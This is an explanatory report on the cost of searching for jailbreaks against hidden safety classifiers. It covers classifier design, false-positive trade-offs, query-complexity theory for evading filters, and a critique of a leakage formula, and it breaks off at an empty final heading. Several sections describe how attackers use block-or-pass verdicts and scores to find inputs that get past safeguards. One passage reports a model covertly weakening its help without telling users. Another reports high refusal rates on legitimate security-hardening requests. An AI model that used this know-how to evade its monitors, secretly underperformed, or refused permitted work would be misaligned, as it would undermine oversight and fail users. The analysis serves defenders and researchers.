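# Attackers, defenders and hidden safety classifiers: what it costs to search for a jailbreak

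## What is hidden, what is seen, and who is said to have the advantage

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers train the models they sell to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its developer wants it to refuse. Because refusal training alone has proved unreliable, developers have added safety classifiers. These are models, usually smaller than the main one, that check the user's input, the main model's output, or both, to determine whether to block the exchange. A guarded system consists of the main model with its refusal training, the classifiers, and the monitoring around them.

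Users cannot look inside a system with hidden safety classifiers, so anyone who wants a jailbreak has to search for one by sending a query, reading what comes back, changing something and trying again. Researchers and developers disagree about whether the need to search is a lasting obstacle or only a delay, and much of that disagreement depends on what the searcher can see.

### One request, start to finish

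In the simplest arrangement, a classifier screens a user's prompt before the main model receives it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes OpenAI Moderation, NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard as filters of this kind. Stronger systems also run a check while the main model writes its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with both checks, built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier re-estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a set limit.

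To compute its estimate, the classifier turns the text into a long list of internal values, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum $z$, known as a logit, can be any number, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier blocks text that scores above it. The decision boundary separates the inputs a classifier blocks from those it lets through. With a threshold of 0.5, a reply whose successive scores run 0.03, 0.08, 0.61 stops at the third token. The user sees the reply stop but can't see whether the last score was 0.61 or 0.99.

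Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rearranged these checks for a later Claude model. A probe, which is a small formula applied to the main model's own internal values, runs on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange on to a larger classifier that reads the request and the reply together. The final decision rests on a weighted sum of the two logits:

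$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe reading of 2 and a classifier reading of −3 combine to give −0.25, or a score of about 0.44, so a low classifier reading can outweigh a high probe reading. In a month of traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, roughly one flag for every 110 escalations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the system has two stages so that a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

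When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusal training, classifiers, and "offline detection", which works after the model has replied. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. The model may therefore refuse one user and answer another who sends the same words.

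### What a developer can hide

Secrecy here comes in pieces, and a developer can publish one piece while keeping the next:

- The classifier's weights, meaning its learned numbers. Companies normally keep these to themselves, though OpenAI has released a classifier for anyone to download, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* reports.
- The training data. Sharma and colleagues explain that a language model generated theirs from written rules, and add that they leave out some details for security.
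- The rules themselves. Anthropic calls its list of permitted and forbidden content a constitution, and the 2025 paper prints the constitutions in full.
- The score.
- The threshold, which a developer can move without telling anyone.
- Which component acted. A refusal may come from the main model's training or from a classifier at either end. During Fable 5's first release even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered them, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.
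- Whether any classifier exists, or acted on this request.

Anthropic tried the last of these at launch. When Fable 5 detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it gave deliberately weaker help without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document, expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reversed it about a day later after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Full concealment also affects honest users, who cannot tell whether a bad answer is a model failure or was deliberately weakened.

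How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the system reveals. With verdict-only feedback, the attacker learns only whether the system blocked the request, which is at most one bit of information. With score feedback, the attacker also sees the number behind the verdict and can tell which of two blocked requests came closer to passing. With white-box access, the attacker sees all of the classifier's weights and internal values and can study it on a private machine without sending the company anything.

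Real use does not fit these levels exactly, because a request that passes also returns a reply, which gives the attacker information. How useful this is depends on the reader, since someone without training in chemistry cannot easily tell a correct procedure from a wrong one. Public tests have given participants more information than this. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to their testers and told them, after a first submission, which answers were detailed enough to count. Anthropic then opened a public demonstration with an automatic grader. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the grader gave participants a tighter feedback loop than a real attacker would have.

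### Why the defender cannot simply block more

Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking makes it catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges it lets through. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) treats the two rates separately in its mathematics for monitors that read whole conversation histories. The false-negative rate bounds the chance of a safety failure, whatever the attacker does, while the false-positive rate governs how much helpfulness honest users lose.

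Untuned classifiers can raise many false alarms. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, tested two general-purpose models as classifiers on 464 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The better model missed 0.86% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16% of the harmless ones, while the other missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and were designed to resemble dangerous requests, so ordinary patients would probably set off fewer false alarms.

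Anthropic's first prototype had the same problem on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first, and the system refused about 44% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. For the improved version, they first set limits on false positives, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits, so the strength of the defence depended on how many false positives they allowed.

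Two figures from this work are widely quoted. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. That figure is for a version with rules about chemical weapons only. Sharma and colleagues give a false-positive rate of about 1.74% for rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, in a shadow deployment (a trial on live traffic) that ran through December 2025.

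The two figures behind Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals, 0.38% and 0.05%, measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, while the second is the share of all queries that the new system would refuse, including any that deserved it. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the two systems, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs in that comparison refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The newer system still has a very low refusal rate and takes far less compute to run.

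An average over all traffic also shows little about who gets blocked. Most people never ask about toxins or software exploits, but people who work on them run into the classifier constantly. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems, and found outright refusals in 12.2% of them. Requests for help hardening a system were refused 43.8% of the time, while requests about reading logs, which seldom use attack vocabulary, were never refused. These refusals may not come from separate classifiers, so they show how a model's safety behaviour as a whole affects such users. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a report that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers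 at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false positives. It set the classifiers to block requests that it knew were probably harmless, and calls this extra blocked area a safety margin. It reasons that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary then still lands among harmless requests. At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The fallback makes such a wide margin tolerable because a false positive gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. Repairs can also add false positives. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June 2026, Anthropic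 trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but, the company says, flags harmless coding requests more often.

### The two claims

The argument that attackers have the advantage starts from an old asymmetry in computer security. As the pseudonymous jeybird248 points out in *The Jailbreak Arms Race*, the defender has to block every way through, while the attacker needs only one. The attacker also chooses an approach after the developer has settled on a defence. Cunningham and colleagues, who build defences, concede that "no defenses are perfectly robust" and that adversaries typically find new attacks on defences that used to work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) concluded from tests with biosecurity and cybersecurity questions that attackers kept "a considerable advantage" over the defences of the time.

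Those who think the defender has the advantage accept that holes exist but dispute how easily an attacker can find one and keep it. The attacker has to search without seeing the classifiers, and failed attempts leave a record. Anthropic argues that on a live service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers once it learned of a hole. It did none of this during its week-long public demonstration, and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* also starts from the premise that holes exist, and considers how a company could contain the worst misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models.

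The claim that an attacker needs only one way through assumes that a single jailbreak is useful enough. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock a single behaviour, whereas a weapons project needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore aimed their defence at universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. The defender's argument assumes that the company can connect failed attempts to one another and to a person, and that the attacker searches on the company's own system, where the company can record the attempts.

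### Three meanings of "advantage"

The two camps often answer different questions. Cost per success is what an attacker spends to get one working jailbreak, counting queries, accounts, time and money. If every query costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected cost is $c/p$. A defence that makes $p$ a hundred times smaller makes the expected cost a hundred times larger, but still finite.

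The camps mostly agree that a defender probably can't prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic writes that full robustness is "probably impossible" and, in the same post, that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". These statements are consistent, because a jailbreak can be possible and still be hard to produce. How reassuring that difficulty is depends on the harm. The expense and effort deter most would-be fraudsters, and the few who persist do limited damage. The same difficulty is much less reassuring when one success could help someone release a pathogen.

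Suppose new classifiers raise the price of a jailbreak from $1,000 to $10,000, and better search tools then bring it down to $2,000. To tell who gains as both sides spend more, we would need to know what each side paid for its move and what the next move will cost. Widening the classifier's margin also blocks some customers, which limits how often the defender can respond to an attack that way. The attacker's cost per use depends on how many people share a jailbreak and how long it works. If a thousand people share one for a month, it costs each of them very little, but if the developer closes it the next day, a single day's use has to repay the whole search.

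## How many queries a search needs when only the verdict is visible

The expected cost $c/p$ applies to an attacker who guesses independently each time and learns nothing from refusals. An attacker who uses refusals to choose the next request may have a much lower expected cost. Each verdict carries at most one bit, but that limit matters less than which requests the attacker is able to send.

### Guessing and halving

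Suppose a fraction $p$ of the requests an attacker might send would work as jailbreaks, and the attacker picks among them at random. The first $n$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. The mean number of tries up to the first success is $1/p$. If one request in a million works, the mean is a million tries, but the actual number varies widely. The attacker has an even chance of success after about 693,000 tries and a 95% chance after about three million. If the defender makes working requests ten times rarer, these numbers of tries grow about tenfold.

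A guided search can need far fewer queries. Suppose an attacker has a list of one million candidates, only one of which works, and can ask yes-or-no questions about the list. If each question halves the remaining candidates, about 20 questions are enough, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. If each question tests a single candidate, the attacker needs about 500,000 tests on average. (Random guessing takes about a million because it can test the same candidate more than once.) Each answer is one bit in both searches, but testing candidates one at a time takes about 25,000 times as many queries as halving the list.

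The entropy formula from information theory explains the gap. If the answer to a question is yes with probability $q$, the answer carries on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. An even split has $q = 1/2$ and carries one full bit. The first one-candidate test has $q = 10^{-6}$ and carries about 0.00002 bits, since the attacker already knows that the answer is almost certainly no. Picking out one candidate in a million takes $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 19.9 bits. Even splits supply that in 20 questions. One-candidate tests supply about 0.00004 bits each, averaged over the whole search, so they take half a million. Search is slow when the attacker has no question whose answer is in real doubt.

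A combination lock with six dials of ten digits also has a million settings. If the lock gives no sign until all six dials are right, a thief needs about 500,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 60. A seventh dial makes the right setting ten times rarer, which multiplies the average number of tries by ten on the silent lock but adds at most ten tries on the clicking lock. Halving behaves like the clicking lock, because the number of questions grows with $\log(1/p)$ and each tenfold drop in $p$ adds only three or four.

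Each query to a guarded system tests one input, so it rules out other candidates only if the attacker can infer something about them from the verdict. Suppose a million versions of a request are ordered from most to least harmful, and a classifier blocks every version up to some point and passes the rest. One query in the middle settles half the list, and 20 queries find the most harmful version that passes. Real inputs are not ordered this way. Researchers studying spam filters have analyzed mathematically how much order an attacker needs.

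### Linear filters

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, treat a message as a list of $n$ features, such as whether each of $n$ words appears in it. The filter blocks some messages and passes others. The attacker has an ideal message $x^a$, the spam they would send if there were no filter, and pays a cost for departing from it:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$. For a spammer, for instance, removing the product's name has a higher cost than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter passes, and the attacker wants a message at or near that cost.

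Lowd and Meek call a class of filters ACRE learnable (ACRE stands for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always reaches the minimum cost in a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the filter and the starting messages. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost within a factor $k$ of the minimum, the class is ACRE $k$-learnable. When growth isn't polynomial, it is usually exponential, such as $2^n$, which passes $10^{30}$ at 100 features.

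The definition favors the attacker by assuming that they know which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of feature values, and start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes.

A linear filter blocks a message if the weighted sum of the message's features exceeds a threshold, much as the last step of a safety classifier does with the network's internal values. For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can get within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimal cost, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, in polynomially many queries. The proof relies on a flat boundary having the same slope everywhere. The attacker can find a feature's weight by measuring how far that feature can move before the verdict flips, and the $n$ weights together describe the slope of the whole boundary. Each measurement repeatedly halves the range of possible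 values, so extra precision takes only a few more queries.

Words are either present or absent, so an attacker can't vary them gradually. With such features, Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems without exponential work in the worst case. If every change counts equally, however, their algorithm can find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It needs only polynomially many queries and does this without learning the whole filter.

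They also give a case in which search fails. A filter passes exactly two messages, and the attacker starts with the one that serves them less well. The filter blocks everything else, so its verdicts give no clue to the better message, and the attacker can find it only by "a lucky guess or an exponential brute-force search". A short formula can describe such a filter, so even a simple defence can be hard to search. But no email service could use this filter, because a usable one has to pass nearly all honest mail. The example doesn't settle whether the harmful messages that a usable filter misses can be as hard to find.

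A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients. They simulated an attacker who could change only the words on a given list, with 1,000 runs for each filter and list.

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes: median queries (maximum) | Maximum entropy: median queries (maximum) |
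|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 (6,472,000) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 (656,000) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 (755,000) | 9,000 (78,000) |

More than half of the messages that the search found had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none cost over 50% more than the minimum. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek chose their algorithm because it was easy to analyse, and they expect that an attacker who knew the domain could use far fewer queries. A spammer with a dummy account may have had little trouble sending ten thousand test messages, but that is a lot to send to a company that investigates repeated flags.

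### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to nonlinear boundaries. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it passes form a convex set. Examples include linear filters and detectors that pass only inputs within a certain distance of normal traffic.

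The attacker again wants an input that passes at a cost within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum. At the start, the attacker knows only that the minimum lies between a lower and an upper bound. If $G_0$ is the upper bound divided by the lower one, the number of halving steps that narrow the range to the desired precision is

$$L_\varepsilon=\left\lceil \log_2\frac{\log_2 G_0}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil$$

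If the blocked set is convex and the attacker's cost is the weighted sum of the feature changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula, Nelson and colleagues' best algorithm needs on the order of $L_\varepsilon+\sqrt{L_\varepsilon}\,D$ queries for $D$ features. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of $D$ and $L_\varepsilon$. If the passed set is convex instead, their randomised method takes on the order of $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is still polynomial, but it comes to $10^{15}$ for 1,000 features.

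The search needs few queries when the blocked set is convex. All the inputs within a given total cost of the attacker's ideal form a diamond shape with $2D$ corners. If the filter blocks every corner, it must also block everything inside the diamond, because the blocked set is convex, so $2D$ queries are enough to rule out the whole diamond. If some corner passes, the attacker has found a lower-cost evasion. Either result narrows the range of possible values for the minimum evasion cost.

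Now let the attacker measure cost as ordinary straight-line distance. The diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners, and a modest number of blocked points no longer rules out its interior. Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm then needs at least

$$\alpha_\varepsilon^{(D-2)/2}\quad\text{queries, where}\quad \alpha_\varepsilon=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}$$

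Suppose there are 1,000 features, the bounds start a factor of 1,024 apart, and the attacker will accept twice the minimal cost, so that $\varepsilon = 1$ and $L_\varepsilon = 4$. With the summed cost, even the paper's simplest algorithm needs at most $2D \cdot L_\varepsilon$, or 8,000 queries. With straight-line distance, $\alpha_\varepsilon$ is 4/3 and the lower bound is about $10^{62}$ queries. Both calculations use the same family of classifiers, number of features and precision. Only the cost function differs, and it determines whether a single verdict can rule out many inputs at once.

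These algorithms only need to learn enough about the boundary to find one near-optimal evasion. They don't have to reconstruct all of it, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex boundary. So a developer can't infer that outsiders could never evade a hidden classifier just because they could never copy it.

The proofs assume that the classifier doesn't change during the search, always gives the same answer to the same input, and belongs to a family that the attacker knows. As in Lowd and Meek's work, the attacker also knows the features and can query any point. Nelson and colleagues point out that real attackers would face noisy answers and partly unknown features. Real attackers would also have to query with real objects such as emails, so even after working out the ideal feature values, they would still have to write a message that produced them. The proofs don't account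 for stealth either, although many of the queries are close to the message the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's purpose easy to guess.

### Image classifiers

The decision boundaries of neural networks are generally neither flat nor convex, so none of these guarantees covers them, but verdict-only search has still worked on them. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) used only a network's final label to find misclassified images that looked almost the same as images the network classified correctly. In outline, their search started from a misclassified image, tried small random changes, and kept those that brought it closer to a correctly classified image while it stayed misclassified.

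On 250 photographs and three standard networks, the search ended with changes about as small as those that white-box methods found. For ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75\times10^{-7}$ and $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for two white-box methods. Hiding all scores and weights therefore did not stop an attacker from getting roughly the same result as someone with full access. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities.

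Showing only the verdict did make the search longer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, wrote that the main obstacle to using the earlier method in practice was the number of queries it needed, and that it wasted some of them by discarding failed attempts. Their method combined many verdicts, including those from failed attempts, to estimate which direction led across the boundary. It needed significantly fewer queries than earlier verdict-only methods. If the network's score varies smoothly near the boundary, their analysis guarantees that the search converges to a point that small adjustments cannot improve, though there may be a better point elsewhere.

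The entropy formula helps explain why one-bit answers were enough. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, so about half of the small random steps from a point on it land on each side. Brendel and colleagues' method used this rate to adjust its step size. When the two verdicts are about equally likely, a query yields nearly a full bit, so an attacker who reaches the boundary can keep making informative queries. But these bits describe only the nearby part of the boundary, and the search still needs a great many of them because an image has thousands of pixel values.

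### What changes with text

The image methods depend on small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Words can't be changed gradually in this way. Replacing one can change a classifier's internal values a lot, and there is no general way to construct a text halfway between two others.

An attacker can't directly control the classifier's features. In Lowd and Meek's spam filters, the features were mostly words, which the attacker could add or remove. A neural safety classifier computes its features from the whole text, so an attacker who knew which internal values would pass would still have to find a text that produced them. Nelson and colleagues described this problem for email. A linear last layer therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole network easy to search.

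Success is also measured differently for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. An attacker altering an image only needs to keep it close enough to the original that it looks the same. A rewritten request may pass the classifier because it no longer asks for anything harmful. To succeed, it must pass the classifiers, avoid a refusal from the main model and get a correct answer, and counting changed words measures none of these. The classifier's boundary may also move during the search, and Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a filter that its owner often retrains.

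Without these theorems, attackers have no guarantee that a polynomial number of queries will be enough. Defenders can't cite the exponential lower bounds either, because those are worst-case results about other families of classifiers. How many queries a search needs is therefore an empirical question. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a search that used only the verdicts and succeeded against deployed text classifiers, but triggered many flags.

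### Do rarer holes add only a constant?

In online discussion of AI safety, it has been claimed that when a defender makes holes ten times rarer, the attacker's search time rises only by a fixed amount, as it does on the clicking lock. The evidence cited is a 2022 study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If the study showed this, reducing a classifier's failure rate would be a losing strategy, because each tenfold improvement would add only the same small delay.

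*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes that study. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character came to harm. After training a baseline classifier, the researchers hired contractors to find continuations it wrongly let through, and trained new versions on what the contractors found. In the first of three rounds, contractors worked unaided. In the second, a language model paraphrased their examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested replacement words.

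The researchers timed contractors as they attacked the baseline and the final classifier. Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time per successful example, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 minutes to 26 with it.

The researchers also measured how often each classifier failed on ordinary material. Contractors labelled 2,447 of 100,033 randomly drawn snippets as injurious. The baseline classifier missed 2 of these, and the three later versions missed 3, 2 and 2. The test showed no drop in the failure rate, and Redwood's later post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, acknowledges that adversarial training failed to reduce it. But with so few misses, chance could have hidden even a tenfold difference.

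The claim may come from a large drop in failures reported elsewhere in the study. About 2.4% of the random snippets were injurious, and the classifiers missed only 0.002% to 0.003% of all snippets, a reduction of around a thousandfold. That reduction is relative to having no classifier, and the baseline had already achieved it. Attack time doubled between the baseline and the final version, so the two figures describe different changes and don't show that a thousandfold gain in safety only doubled attackers' effort.

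The increase in time looks more like a multiple than a fixed addition. The added time was 13 minutes with the tool and 24 without it, while the ratios were close, at 2.0 and 2.2. But the 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute average runs from 31 to 67 minutes, so the data cannot rule out a fixed addition.

Ziegler and colleagues also gave the attackers more than verdicts. Contractors saw the classifier's score, and their tool ranked its suggestions by how far they lowered that score. It also highlighted the words that mattered most, which it worked out from the classifier's internal values. Someone who saw only "blocked" or "passed" would probably have taken longer. The classifier's thresholds were also unusually strict, and it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. That did little harm here because the story generator could try another sentence.

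The times also depend on what counts as a success. Contractors mostly found borderline cases that only hinted at an injury. Redwood Research reports that after the paper came out, one of its researchers used the tools to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which took about 40 minutes. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the blocking threshold. Redwood suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. It called its first announcement too positive, but did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails.

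The study does show that how rare a miss is depends on which snippets are counted. Among random snippets, the baseline classifier let an injurious one through about once in 50,000. Someone reading random snippets at ten seconds each would need roughly 139 hours to find a miss. Contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes because they wrote sentences meant to get past the classifier, and misses were far more common among those. One rate can also change without the other. Adversarial training doubled the contractors' time per example but did not change the failure rate on random snippets, and a defender could likewise cut failures on ordinary traffic without slowing a skilled attacker. The $p$ in $1/p$ depends on both the classifier and how the candidates are produced, so a failure rate measured on ordinary traffic cannot be used in its place. To test the claim, researchers would have to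 measure $p$ on the attacker's own candidates for several classifiers with very different failure rates, and record the search time for each.

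## What each additional visible signal is worth to the attacker

Services often show more than whether a request was blocked. Some return token probabilities (the chances the model gave to each word it might have written) or the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An error message may name the component that blocked a request. An attacker can use any of these to choose the next request, so a developer deciding what to show needs some idea of how many queries each one saves the attacker.

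In *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), Kaneko and Baldwin proposed a formula that converts the information in a reply into a minimum number of queries, and tested it on seven models. Their experiments give rough figures for what extra signals are worth, although the formula does not give a true minimum.

### Measuring a hint in bits

Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about one thing by seeing another. Suppose a guarded system refuses a request, and the attacker wants to know whether a classifier or the main model's own training caused the refusal. The two causes seem equally likely, but 90% of classifier refusals are short and 90% of the model's own refusals are long. Call the cause $T$ and the length of the refusal $Z$.

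Before seeing the refusal, the attacker lacks one full bit about $T$, by the entropy formula with $q = 1/2$. A brief refusal makes the attacker 90% sure that a classifier acted, which leaves $H(0.9)$, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. A long refusal leaves the same amount. The mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(Z;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid Z)\approx 1-0.47=0.53\text{ bits}$$

The mutual information between length and cause would be zero if the two were independent, and one bit if length always revealed the cause. One bit is the maximum, no matter how many refusals the attacker sees, because the attacker lacked only one bit to begin with.

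### From bits to queries

Kaneko and Baldwin treat every attack as an attempt to infer some target $T$ from what the service shows. The target may be whether an attack succeeds, the wording of a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or a text that the developer has trained the model to forget. They call $I(Z;T)$ the leakage per query and claim that an attacker who wants a chance of failure no higher than $\varepsilon$ needs at least

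$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For a 1% chance of failure the numerator is 6.64, so a service that leaks 0.1 bits per query would force at least 67 queries, and one that leaks 0.2 bits at least 34. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university in Abu Dhabi where both authors work, presents the result as a budget. A developer could multiply the leakage per query by the number of queries it allows in an hour to get an upper limit on an attacker's progress.

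Kaneko and Baldwin use the sequential probability ratio test, a standard statistical procedure, to show that an attacker can come close to this minimum. The test applies to a yes-or-no target that stays fixed while the attacker collects replies. After each reply, the attacker divides the probability of that reply if the answer is yes by its probability if the answer is no, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The attacker stops and decides once the total goes above $\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ or below its negative.

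Suppose the attacker in the example sends the same request repeatedly, the same component refuses it each time, and only the length of the refusal varies. A brief refusal is nine times as likely to come from a classifier as from the model, so it adds $\log_2 9$, or 3.17, to the total, and a long one subtracts 3.17. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the test stops when the total passes 6.63 in either direction, which happens once one kind of refusal outnumbers the other by three. On average, the total moves toward the right answer by 2.54 per query, and the test ends after 3.7 queries.

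Kaneko and Baldwin's argument assumes that this average gain is within a factor of two of the mutual information. In the example, the gain is 2.54, nearly five times the mutual information of 0.53. The formula therefore gives a minimum of 12.5 queries for a task that their procedure finishes in fewer than four.

### Why the formula isn't a minimum

The simplest counterexample is a reply that reveals a yes-or-no target exactly. It leaks one bit and the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 30 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$. The formula also fails when replies are noisy. With the brief and long refusals, an attacker could skip the sequential test, send the request five times and go with the majority. This gives the wrong answer 0.86% of the time and takes fewer than half the formula's minimum number of queries.

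The proof starts correctly from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, but one later step is wrong. For a yes-or-no target, the inequality implies that anyone who guesses $T$ with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ must have collected at least $H(T)-H(\varepsilon)$ bits about it. For an evenly balanced target and a 1% error rate, that is $1-0.08$, or 0.92 bits. The proof then correctly states that $H(\varepsilon)$ is smaller than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, but wrongly concludes that the attacker must collect $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Subtracting the larger number would only weaken the requirement, to $1-6.64$ bits, which is negative and rules nothing out.

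The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published on OpenReview for the NeurIPS 2025 conference still contains both the theorem and the faulty line. For targets with more than two possible values, the paper assumes that replies are independent of one another once the target is fixed, but this assumption doesn't apply to a yes-or-no target. The formula does hold when the target has enough possible values. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Fano's inequality requires more than 6.64 bits once the target has a little over 200 possible values, and a hidden system prompt has far more. But the paper classes jailbreak success as a yes-or-no flag.

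The formula does have roughly the right form when each reply is only a weak hint. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) covers the established theory of how many observations it takes to tell two distributions apart. The number depends on standard measures of how much the distributions differ, one of which is the mutual information when the target is evenly balanced. These results hold only up to constant factors, which the claimed minimum ignores. If a reply points to the right answer only 55% of the time, the leakage is 0.0072 bits and the formula gives about 920 queries, while the sequential test needs about 225 on average. A developer who used the formula to set a query limit would allow about four times as many queries as this attacker needs on average.

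Even with a corrected constant, this wouldn't be a theory of jailbreak searches, because learning a fixed fact is a different task from finding an input that works. Kaneko and Baldwin define failure as an attack that has not succeeded after $N$ queries, but their proof bounds the chance that the attacker guesses $T$ wrongly. A thief at the silent combination lock knows after each failed try that the setting was wrong, so the thief can make no errors of inference and still not open the lock.

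$T$ can also be read as whether the current request succeeds. If one random request in a million works, a verdict leaks about 0.00002 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of about 310,000 queries for a 99% chance of success. Random guessing takes 4.6 million. The formula's minimum is too high for learning a fixed fact and, on this reading, about fifteen times lower than the number of queries a random guesser needs.

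An attacker who learns nothing from refusals needs only $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/p$ tries to reduce the chance of failure to $\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the chance that one guess works. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles the number of tries instead of multiplying it by a hundred. Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that leaking even a little information reduces the number of queries from about $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the number already grows only logarithmically without a leak. Useful feedback can reduce the $1/p$ factor by steering the attacker toward requests that are more likely to work.

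Other researchers already use the formula. For example, *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, applies it unchanged.

### What the experiments measured

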